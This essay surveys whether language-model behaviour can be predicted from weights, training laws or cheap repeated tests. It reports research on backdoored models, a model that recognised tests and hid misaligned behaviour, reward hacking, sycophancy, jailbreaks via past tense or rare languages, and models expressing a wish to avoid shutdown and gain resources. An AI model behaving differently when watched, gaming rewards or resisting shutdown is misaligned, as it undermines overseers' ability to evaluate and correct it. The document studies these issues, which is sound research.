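The equation is correct, but having the weights is very different from knowing what they will do. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write and read the weights of small networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated and extended the work in three days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra wrote a network that plays the video game Breakout, and two language models translated its weights back into Python code. The code chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Nanda's comparison with a compiled program fits this network almost literally, because Astra designed a strategy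 before encoding it in about 4% of the weights. Ordinary training produces a network that nobody designed and that uses nearly all of its weights.

Astra could read much less from trained networks. It recognized familiar games mostly from the first layer's weights, which work almost like a map of where objects appear on the board. When Goworek and colleagues trained a network on a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game. But it wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stand still to hit them.

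The researchers also gave Astra the weights of two language models with 190 million parameters each. They had poisoned one so that a certain keyword would make it write gibberish.

| What Astra had to pick out from the weights | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterward | 7 of 10 |
| An add-on that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
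| An add-on with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Flipping a coin would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, so only the first and third results are good evidence of any ability. Astra never found a trigger or described the harmful behavior, even when it chose correctly. Goworek and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet tell what a trained model will do by reading its weights.

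Researchers can run a model and watch its internal activity, but *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out that such methods can't detect a hidden behavior unless someone knows which inputs to try. Anyone with the poisoned model's training data, however, could search that data for gibberish and find the keyword next to it. If researchers could work out everything that follows from the weights, the training history would add nothing. Since they can't, it may be the quickest way to find a behavior.

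The equation also can't be used before a model exists, because there is no *W* yet. Forecasting a future model's behavior requires some relation between training and outcome. Naomi Saphra gave Quanta Magazine (2025) the opposing view, adapting a famous line about evolution: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

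Her article in The Gradient gives an example from her own work, in which her coauthors trained text classifiers with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. One cluster might have contained slower runs that would eventually join the other. The team looked at earlier checkpoints and found that some runs moved to the better cluster, while others became more firmly stuck. They couldn't have told the slow runs from the stuck ones by studying only the finished classifiers. Nanda could rightly reply that this is a question about training, and that nobody needs the answer to find out how one of the classifiers behaves, but the answer matters a great deal to anyone about to train another.

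### People need help with today's models

Developers have built very capable systems mostly by trying things, measuring the results and fixing what went wrong. Biderman and colleagues call the view that this is enough "engineering sufficiency". They don't dispute that these methods have worked, but they object that the methods improve one system at a time, so developers can't anticipate failures, and what works at one scale is a poor guide to what will work at the next.

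A related view, called safety pragmatism, holds that because people are already using language models, developers should reduce harm with the tools they have instead of waiting for a theory. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind takes a similar position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely but came to see this as "far out of reach". It now works on specific safety problems and judges its methods by whether they help on a measurable task.

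The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%. They did this before the model's release, without needing a theory of how it had come to recognize tests.

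This case is a strong argument for studying finished models, but it also shows what a theory of training could add. If repeated adjustments to training partly caused the problem, as Mallen and Shlegeris suspect, the next model may have it too unless the developers change how they train it. They can't learn what to change from the correction at Anthropic.

Biderman and colleagues also point out that many corrections are fragile. Users have got around safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken safety training. After Google Photos labeled Black people as apes, Google spent years trying to correct the system and finally disabled its recognition of primates, which stopped the insult without fixing the cause. Such failures do not prove that theories of training will lead to better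 remedies. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term measures are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them.

Some critics of the pragmatic approach worry more about its effect on science. In a comment on the article from Nanda's team, Richard Ngo argues that researchers who must always justify the impact of their work will miss the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. There are plenty of historical examples for both views, so studying language models is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

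### The most important recipes are secret

A law about training is hard to test on a model when only its developer knows how it was trained. Companies have also become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that they disclose least about training data and computing power. Part of the drop may come from new criteria and newly included companies. But among the six companies scored in all three years of the index, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

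Public weights do not solve this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable models it examined with downloadable weights came with the data information that the standard definition of open source requires. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026) argues that these summaries still hide the practices and reasons behind the data. The summaries are also unlikely to be precise enough for a scientific law that needs, for instance, the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data.

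Secrecy makes finished models harder to study too. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. It identifies three obstacles for researchers:

- **Versioning.** The company may change the system without changing its name, or withdraw it, so a later test may not be a test of the same thing.
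- **Credit assignment.** The system may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software. A researcher who sees a refusal can't tell whether the language model or a filter produced it.
- **Restricted information.** Researchers usually can't see the probabilities of answers the model did not give. Suppose a camper without a pillow fills an old sweater with something. A model with a grasp of physical objects should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is "clothes". A closed model returns only the first choice.

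The consequences depend on what a researcher wants to establish.

| Aim | Closed model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behavior is possible | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only with a stable version | Sufficient |
| Compare models | Only with stable versions, separated from other software | Sufficient |
| Explain behavior using outputs | Only if all three obstacles are removed | Sufficient |
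| Explain behavior using internal mechanisms | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient, but may also require data or training code |

Closed models are still the right choice for some research. Hundreds of millions of people use language models, and anyone studying how these products affect their users should study the products themselves. A single dangerous answer can also justify action, because it proves that the system can give one. But researchers need much more information to explain why the system gave that answer or to predict whether its successor will do the same.

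The argument from secrecy therefore applies most strongly to outsiders who want to test detailed laws on commercial models. Company staff can test them, and sometimes outside collaborators can too, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Some laws depend on features that almost all training recipes share. McCoy and colleagues needed no secret information to make predictions about GPT-4, because they knew its training included predicting text from the Internet.

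Outsiders studying laws about the details of a training recipe have to experiment on open models and assume that the results carry over to commercial ones. They can make this assumption more credible by showing that a law holds across very different open models, but they can't check it directly.

### Training may be too complicated, or too random

Some skeptics doubt that useful theories of training are possible. Simon and colleagues believe in such a theory, but they acknowledge that the parts of a training run interact in complicated ways, that small changes to the settings can matter, and that nobody has a simple description of natural data. Skeptics can add that capable people have worked on the problem for decades without success.

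Simon and colleagues reply that large models are recent, that other major sciences also took decades, and that theories of small parts of the process are already useful. Developers can use some of these theories to carry settings from a small model to a large one. Biderman and colleagues likewise expect theories of AI to be approximate and limited to certain domains. They argue that partial theories can make successful predictions, citing scaling laws, memorization and the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first.

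But these examples mostly concern loss or the statistics of text, and few concern how an assistant treats its users. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, research on internal mechanisms to biology, and research on personality and goals to psychology. They admit that their theory is the furthest from questions of personality and goals. A mathematical theory of training could therefore succeed on its own terms and still not explain sycophancy.

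The role of chance in training is a separate difficulty. Biderman and colleagues respond that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics all describe random processes successfully. A geneticist can't say which version of a gene a child will inherit from a parent, but can give the odds. A law about training could likewise give the odds that a model will learn a particular rule. If seven training runs in ten produce models that learn one rule and the rest produce models that learn another, the average may describe none of the models, but a law could still predict the proportion.

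Such a law is more useful when runs vary less. Suppose models from one recipe invent sources in 26% of answers on average, and models from another do so in 30%. If the standard deviation across runs of each recipe is one percentage point, a model from the first recipe will almost always be better. If it is five points, a model from the second recipe will be better about 29% of the time, assuming normal distributions. A company that trains only one large model would then learn little from the law about the model it gets.

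Others think AI systems will make the question obsolete by doing the research themselves, and that people won't need to understand the results as long as the models get better. Biderman and colleagues object that this confuses improvement with understanding, and that developers still couldn't foresee their models' failures. Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved, though that forecast may be wrong. Their better argument is that people can't oversee AI systems without some theory they can understand, unless they trust the systems to oversee each other.

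Automated research could also help both sides. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote most of the code for the study by Goworek and colleagues, which is partly why it took only three days. The same kind of help could make it practical to train and compare many small models.

### Measuring every release instead

Predicting a new model's behavior may seem unnecessary if testing it is cheap enough. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes tests that use fixed public prompts and run the same way on every model. Some tests require the model to reply with a single word or choice, which a simple program can score. In others, language models label longer answers using categories that a person has written and checked. Tests of coding agents compare what an agent did to the files with what it said it had done. Prompt-only tests cost a median of three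 cents per model, and tests of coding agents cost about two dollars per configuration.

One person can repeat such a study on every new release and use the results to make forecasts. Parikh found a trend in how models respond to users who try to get them to agree, and two models released during the study followed it. A researcher could have predicted their behavior from this trend without knowing anything about their training.

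Parikh does not claim that these tests replace theory, and acknowledges their limits. Each test uses only one wording, though changing a single word can reverse a result. Public prompts may end up in training data. Size, price tier and recipe all change along with release date, so the tests can't identify what caused the trend, and it may not last.

A fixed test can also stop measuring what it used to measure, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rare behaviors are expensive to find even at these prices. A tester needs about three million independent conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in a million. That behavior would occur about a hundred times a day in a product with 100 million daily conversations. A theory of training might not predict something so rare either.

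The most basic limit of testing a finished model is that the test comes after the developer has paid for the training run. It also can't show which change to the training recipe would have avoided a problem it finds. But researchers need repeated measurements to test any theory of why behavior changes, and tests that need few resources let them collect these for many models and checkpoints.

### Facts that could settle the disagreement

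Part of this disagreement is about priorities. Someone who has to decide whether to release a model next week and someone who wants to understand language models in general can reasonably do different research. But the two sides also make different bets about matters of fact:

- **How long findings last.** If most findings about one version also hold for the next, research on finished models is less short-lived than its critics suggest.
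- **Whether behavior changes regularly with training.** If dispositions do not follow size, data and objectives in any stable way, repeated testing is the best anyone can do.
- **Where a trait comes from.** If post-training creates a trait, changing post-training addresses the cause. If the trait comes from pretraining, every new post-trained model may need the same correction.
- **Whether deliberate changes to data have predictable effects.** A theory that correctly predicts such effects offers developers something that tests of finished models can't.
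- **How much runs of the same recipe differ.** The more they differ, the less a law about the recipe says about any one model.
- **How much researchers can learn from weights.** Better methods would make finished models much easier to audit, but would not by themselves predict what a new recipe will produce.

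## Do findings about one model version hold for the next?

When someone repeats an experiment on a chatbot months later and gets a different result, the reason may be that the new version behaves differently. There are other possible explanations, each with its own check.

| What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|
| The company updated the model without changing its name | Compare dated snapshots, if the company offers them |
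| A new model replaced the old one | Give both models the same test on the same day |
| The company changed the software around the model, such as its hidden instructions | Run the same weights with and without the change |
| The original result was weak, for example because it relied on too few questions | Repeat the experiment on the original model with more trials |

Most of these checks require the old model, which the company may have withdrawn. Without the checks, a failed replication gives little information about whether dispositions carry over from one version to the next.

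The surrounding software matters especially for agents, which act through other programs. Parikh gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the documentation in a project's files. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Gemini CLI, and in all six when it ran in OpenCode, another coding tool. With so few replies, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

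A researcher who repeats an experiment with newly written questions may also see a change even if the model is identical. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) gave two GPT-5.6 models questions from different years. Both models were worse at predicting citations in recent scientific papers than in older ones, but better at answering questions about recent news than about older news.

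### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from March and June 2023. They gave each snapshot 500 primes and 500 composite numbers and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about as good as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes this as a change in performance of up to 60%, but accuracy changed by 33 and 27 percentage points. The roughly 60% figure is the share of questions on which the March and June versions gave different answers. Ordinary randomness can't explain that large a share, because the same version gave different answers on only 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition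 Drift in Language Models* (2026).

The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model could get full marks by always answering "yes". They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They think models acquire abilities in pretraining, and later fine-tuning changes how they use them. The experiment showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed, but not that it had lost an ability.

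The later version of Chen and colleagues' paper, which includes composite numbers, partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The June version of GPT-4 labeled about 99% of all numbers composite. But the March version correctly identified about 70% of the composite numbers, so it did not always answer "prime". The two tests' results may differ because of the numbers used. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than four-fifths of composite numbers are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. A model that labels easy composites correctly and everything else prime would produce both results.

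The June version had also stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. That instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made no difference in June, when the average answer was about 4 characters long instead of 638. Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed this, but pointed out that even the March version often listed the possible divisors without doing the divisions.

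Their objection is weaker against the claim that dispositions change, because a disposition is a rate of behavior and they accept that behavior changed. GPT-4's results on other tasks show that the change was uneven.

| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Wrote code that ran without editing and passed its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
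| Solved a second kind of number puzzle | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Solved visual puzzles | 24.6% | 27.2% |

Some of the largest changes were in how often the model answered and how it formatted its output. The June version put extra text around its code, which could make even correct code fail, because the code had to run exactly as the model wrote it. Scores on the medical exam and the visual puzzles changed by only a few points. GPT-3.5 answered 94.3% of opinion questions in March and 96.7% in June, so even two models from the same company didn't change in the same way.

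Other studies of drift give mixed results. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, which tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and found mostly shifts below 5%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. None of these studies reports the smallest change its method could detect, so it is hard to compare a small shift in one with no shift in another.

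### Results that were weak from the start

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to repeat five published findings about how prompts affect accuracy. The prompts told the model to think step by step, gave it the role of an expert, added an emotional appeal, repeated the question, or described the user as very educated or very uneducated. The researchers tested six models on 150 questions from each of five benchmarks, after checking the questions by hand for errors.

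Only one of the effects reappeared, and only in part. Repeating the question helped the two Llama 3 models but did not significantly help GPT-3.5, although the original study had reported a gain for that model.

Emotional appeals, such as "This is very important to my career", probably never had much effect, so the change of model probably doesn't explain why a later study found so little. The original study reported a relative improvement of 115%, but it had tried 11 appeals and emphasized the best. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original results over all 11, the improvement was 2.58%. Their own experiment found an improvement of about 1%, which was not statistically significant.

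The original study of step-by-step prompting reported an average improvement of almost 36% across 17 models, but the 2024 experiment found no improvement. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that newer models already reason in steps without being told to, so the original result may have been right for older models. This explanation is incomplete, because GPT-3.5 often did not reason in steps unprompted, and the instruction still gave it no significant improvement.

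The experiment can't fully separate weak results from outdated ones, because it changed the questions as well as most of the models. It could also have missed small effects in individual models. The original gain from repeating the question was about 2.7 percentage points in the GPT models. If a model answers 85% of questions correctly, a comparison of two sets of 750 answers has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it would miss a real gain of 2.7 points about two-thirds of the time.

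### The same game six months apart

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, kept the task and the model names the same. They had models play a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount requested, and a player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Human players typically ask for 17.

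The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions per model in early 2024 and repeated the experiment in October.

| Model | Average request, April | Average request, October | Standard deviation, April | Standard deviation, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19.00 | 19.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.01 | 19.06 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.99 | 19.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.51 | 15.65 | 2.57 | 1.66 |

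GPT-4's request was 19 every time in both periods. Claude 3 Sonnet's requests shifted from almost always 20 to almost always 19. GPT-3.5's average request barely changed, but its requests became less varied, which a comparison of averages would not show.

GPT-4 was less stable than the table suggests. When the prompt included example answers, its average request rose from 12.52 to 13.46. A model that gives the same answer every time may also change internally, because its preference for that answer can weaken slightly without changing its output.

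These were dated snapshots, so a researcher would expect the same model in both periods. The cause of the differences is unknown. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that hardware, software versions and the numerical precision of the weights can affect a model's output, and that companies rarely disclose them.

### Levels and directions

Claude 3 Sonnet asked for more than the typical human player both before and after its request changed from 20 to 19, so that conclusion held. A level is the value of a measure under one set of conditions, such as the average request. A direction is whether that value is higher or lower than under another set of conditions.

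Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, examined both in a donation game. A model can keep a credit or give it away, in which case its partner receives three. The researchers either told the model nothing about its partner, told it that the partner had kept a credit in an earlier round, or told it that some other player had. They usually collected 24 decisions per condition. The table shows how often each model gave.

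| Model | No information | Bad report about the partner | Bad report about someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 92% | 0% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 96% |

A bad report about the partner reduced giving in every case except one. The two DeepSeek rows come from the same weights, so the effect of the report depended on whether the model reasoned before it answered. Someone who turned reasoning on or off between two experiments could easily mistake the difference for drift.

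In repeated tests, the rate of giving without information rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model name stayed the same. If each figure came from 24 decisions, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 40% to 77% and 76% to 98%, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Wu and Xiao accessed their main model through the company's command-line tool, so a change in either that tool or the model's weights could have caused the rise.

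The directions of the effects were more stable. Reports about the partner consistently reduced giving, while reports about someone else consistently had no detectable effect. Some of this evidence spans two models, since the first tests ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later ones on Sonnet 5. But not every direction persisted, since one snapshot responded strongly when the report gave the percentage of players who had complained and another did not respond.

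A simple equation shows why a direction can outlast a level:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *d* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability of giving, and *r* is 1 if the model has received a bad report and 0 if not. The number *b* is the model's general tendency to give, and *d* is the effect of the report. If *b* is 0.4 and *d* is −2, the model gives 60% of the time without a report and 17% with one. Suppose an update makes the model more generous in general, raising *b* to 2.6. The rates rise to 93% and 65%. The report still reduces giving, but by 28 percentage points instead of 43.

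The direction reverses only if an update changes the sign of *d*, which requires changing how the model uses the report. Many updates may change *d* little, for instance when a company adds hidden instructions that affect both conditions equally. This is an assumption, and it could fail for any particular update. The comparison also works only if both conditions run on the same version, as they did in every comparison that Wu and Xiao report.

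Findings about the direction of an effect also hold for more model versions partly because they are less specific. Two unrelated models will agree on the direction about half the time by chance, but their rates will rarely be within a few points of each other. A training-level law that predicts only a direction may therefore hold for more releases than one that predicts a rate, but it is less useful to a developer who needs to know how often a model will misbehave.

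Even when an effect has the same direction across model versions, that direction is specific to the wording tested. In one test with milder reports, Sonnet 5 gave 71% of the time without information about its partner and 96% of the time after being told that its partner "sometimes chose keep", so the report seems to have made the model more generous.

### Directions that reversed

Parikh ran the same test on 45 models released over four years and found that one effect reversed direction and another kept the same direction in every model. The test asks about 20 choices with no clearly right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. It presents each choice both as a neutral question and as a statement that invites agreement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The table shows how much adding "right?" changed the rate of agreement.

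| Model family | Start of the trend | End of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | +4 points | −28 points |
| Claude | +7 points | −32 points |
| Qwen | +16 points | −11 points |

When the user asked for agreement, early models agreed slightly more often, but recent ones agree much less often. Anyone who had tested only the early models would have predicted the wrong direction for the recent ones. But when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", agreement rose above the neutral rate in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Part of this increase may occur because a tentative claim is easier to accept. Testing one model would not have shown which of the two effects would hold in later models.

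Two studies hint at other reversals, though their samples are small. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared three successive Llama models with 70 billion parameters. The older two matched the direction of the human result for 13 of 14 pairs of survey measures, and the newest matched it for 10. Chance could account for that difference. One measure in *IatroBench* (2026), a test of how models omit medical information, fell from +0.82 in GPT-4o to −0.52 in GPT-5.2 and −1.27 in GPT-5.4. Its developers consider the samples too small to establish a trend.

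Some traits seem to depend more on which company made a model than on when it was released. In another of Parikh's tests, users put models under social pressure, for example by begging for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the 38 models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. How the models refused or gave in varied more by company. Anthropic's models tended to name the user's feelings, warn of consequences and offer an alternative. Google's models cited their own nature or rules at three times the average rate.

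A style that persists across a company's releases suggests that part of the company's training recipe persists too, such as reused data or similar instructions to the people who rate answers. Comparing the releases can't show which part.

Trends across releases can also end. Parikh asked 44 models four times each to pick any word, and 27 chose "serendipity" at least once. Within several companies' model families, later releases had been giving the most popular answers to such requests more often, but the latest flagship models partly reversed that trend.

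### How long findings last

No study seems to have tracked a large set of findings across many model releases and counted how many still held. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) measures how long researchers keep using a model, but a finding can remain true of later models after everyone has stopped using the model it was based on.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, concludes that a finding's age alone doesn't determine how far to discount it. A new model may score about the same on an easy task and far better on a hard one. For example, OpenAI's reported score on a set of real programming problems rose from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 74.9% for GPT-5, although the testing setup changed too. The audit also suggests that findings about people and institutions that use AI may stay informative longer than findings about the models.

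In 1975, the psychologist Lee Cronbach made a similar complaint about research on people, writing that "generalizations decay". AI researchers can test a saved copy of an old model beside a new one, a comparison psychologists can't make with people from the past.

A direct study would repeat published findings on their original models and discard any that failed to replicate. It would then run the same tests on every later release and record the level and direction of each result separately. If 10% of the remaining findings failed with each release, 59% would still hold after five releases, compared with only 17% if 30% failed each time.

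Which findings are tested would matter as much as how many. A dramatic reversal is easier to publish than a result that stayed the same, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often findings fail to hold for the next version. A fair sample would have to include ordinary results that nobody has reason to doubt.

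## Do dispositions change predictably with size and training?

Pretraining loss follows a formula, so a developer can estimate it before a run starts. If dispositions followed similar formulas, a researcher could test a few small models and forecast how a much larger one would behave toward its users.

### Tests that language models wrote

Perez, Ringer and colleagues looked for such curves across many traits in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). Writing hundreds of questions by hand for every trait is slow, so they had language models write them. For many traits, one model wrote statements that someone with the trait would agree or disagree with, and another model filtered out the poor ones. Human raters checked samples and agreed with at least 90% of the intended labels. The method produced 154 sets of questions on traits such as risk aversion,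 narcissism and the desire for power.

Perez and colleagues gave these questions to Anthropic's models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, before RLHF and after different amounts of it. Larger models repeated a user's views more often and expressed more desire to acquire resources and keep their current goals. RLHF did not reduce the repetition of users' views and sometimes increased it. It also made models express more desire to avoid being shut down. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that RLHF also pushed political answers in a liberal direction, and that this bias grew with model size.

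Researchers still use these tests. For example, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the sets on narcissism, attitudes to risk and the desire to be more intelligent. But a model that answers "yes" when asked whether it wants power may never seek power when it carries out a task. It also matters who writes the questions. *improving model written evals for ai safety benchmarking* finds that questions about power-seeking written by people differ substantially in topic and meaning from those written by models, so a trend on one set may not appear on the other.

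### Sycophancy in larger models

Sycophancy also increased with size in Google's PaLM models. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports results from three of the 2022 tests, which asked about politics, philosophy and language research and had no correct answers. The 62-billion-parameter model matched the user's view 19.8% more often than the 8-billion-parameter one, and increasing the size to 540 billion parameters added another 10.0%. In preliminary tests, however, finished products such as ChatGPT and Bard showed no significant sycophancy, which suggests that later training or hidden instructions can cancel an effect of size.

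Wei, Huang and colleagues saw no obvious reason why larger models should be more sycophantic, but suggested that they may be better at identifying the answer the user would prefer. A simple formula shows how this could produce the trend:

rate of agreement = 0.5 + 0.5 × *c* × *w*

Here *c* is the share of two-choice questions on which the model can identify the user's preferred answer, and *w* is how strongly it favors that answer when it can. If *w* stays at 0.6 while *c* rises from 0.2 in a smaller model to 0.9 in a larger one, agreement rises from 56% to 77%. The larger model agrees more often only because it can identify the user's preferred answer on more questions.

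Later studies disagree about whether sycophancy rises or falls with model size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) says that it tends to rise, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which larger models resisted it better. In *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which tested small models that graded fantasy characters from images and text, the larger ones were much less sycophantic. The correlation was −0.96, but its reported p-value corresponds to only about six models.

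*Perturbation Probing* (2026) also reports that resistance to sycophancy increased with size in five Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. But the models came from three generations of post-training. The 2-billion-parameter model belonged to Qwen3.5 and the 4-billion-parameter one to Qwen3, so the difference between them could come from post-training instead of size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model family, preference data and test design may all confound these trends.

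The disagreement arises partly because "sycophancy" covers several behaviors. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues followed a 52-billion-parameter model from the 2022 study through reinforcement learning. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback to a user's tastes and its answers to a user's beliefs, but its tendency to repeat a user's mistakes showed no clear trend. Anyone proposing a law about sycophancy would have to specify which of these behaviors it predicts.

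### Trends that reverse

Even a clear trend within one model family may not continue. In inverse scaling, performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or train on more data. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find examples, received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. They tested the tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including some contestants could not use.

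In Hindsight Neglect, a prize-winning task, models must decide whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which good bets pay off and bad ones lose. The final bet has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, but it wins. Taking it was still a mistake, because it loses $46.70 on average. Small models performed at about chance, while larger ones did worse than chance because they answered based on the bet's outcome.

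*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on all 11 tasks. The largest took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, including Hindsight Neglect, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, and on the last it improved throughout. OpenAI reported a similar reversal on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy fell across its earlier models and then jumped to 100% with GPT-4.

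Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task", which here is to check whether the bet paid off. If a model does the real task on a share *t* of the questions, the distractor on a share *d*, and otherwise guesses between two answers, then

accuracy = *t* + (1 − *t* − *d*)/2

A small model that can do neither gets 50%. A medium-sized one with *t* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.65 gets 20%, and a large one with *t* = 0.80 and *d* = 0.15 gets about 83%. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would predict that the large one would do even worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it shows how scores can fall and then rise as two skills improve smoothly.

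The reversals were often incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. On a task about ignoring instructions hidden in a text, the contest models instead improved with size up to a point and then got worse. Adding one solved example to the prompt made PaLM's four remaining inverse trends U-shaped or flat.

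Trends during training are no safer to extrapolate. McKenzie and colleagues tested 15 checkpoints from each of several Anthropic models. On a task that required repeating a sentence without correcting its mistakes, the largest model's performance changed direction several times in a single training run. Their tasks mostly measure abilities, but the same could happen to a disposition that depends on two skills. For example, a smaller model might learn to detect what a user wants to hear, while only a larger one learns to tell when agreement would mislead the user.

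### A law for over-optimizing a reward model

Scale can also mean the length of reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking grew over one run of o3, but four checkpoints from one run are too few to establish a formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a formula for a related problem, in which training pushes a reward model's score too high. Because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, the answers eventually get worse by people's own standards.

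Measuring this with people would have taken too many ratings, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. Gao, Schulman and Hilton called it the gold reward model and had it choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these choices, then trained a language model to maximize a proxy's score and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following

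*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the gain in the gold score. The distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the language model's output has moved from where it started. To calculate the KL divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and average it over the trained model's answers. The constant α sets the benefit of optimization, and β sets how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide.

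The gain peaks where the slope of this curve, α − β log *d* − β, is zero. The peak is at a distance of exp(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β times that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36, at a distance of about 2.7. It falls back to zero at a distance of about 7.4, and beyond that the model is worse than before reinforcement learning. With a better proxy that lowers β to 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79, at a distance of 4.5.

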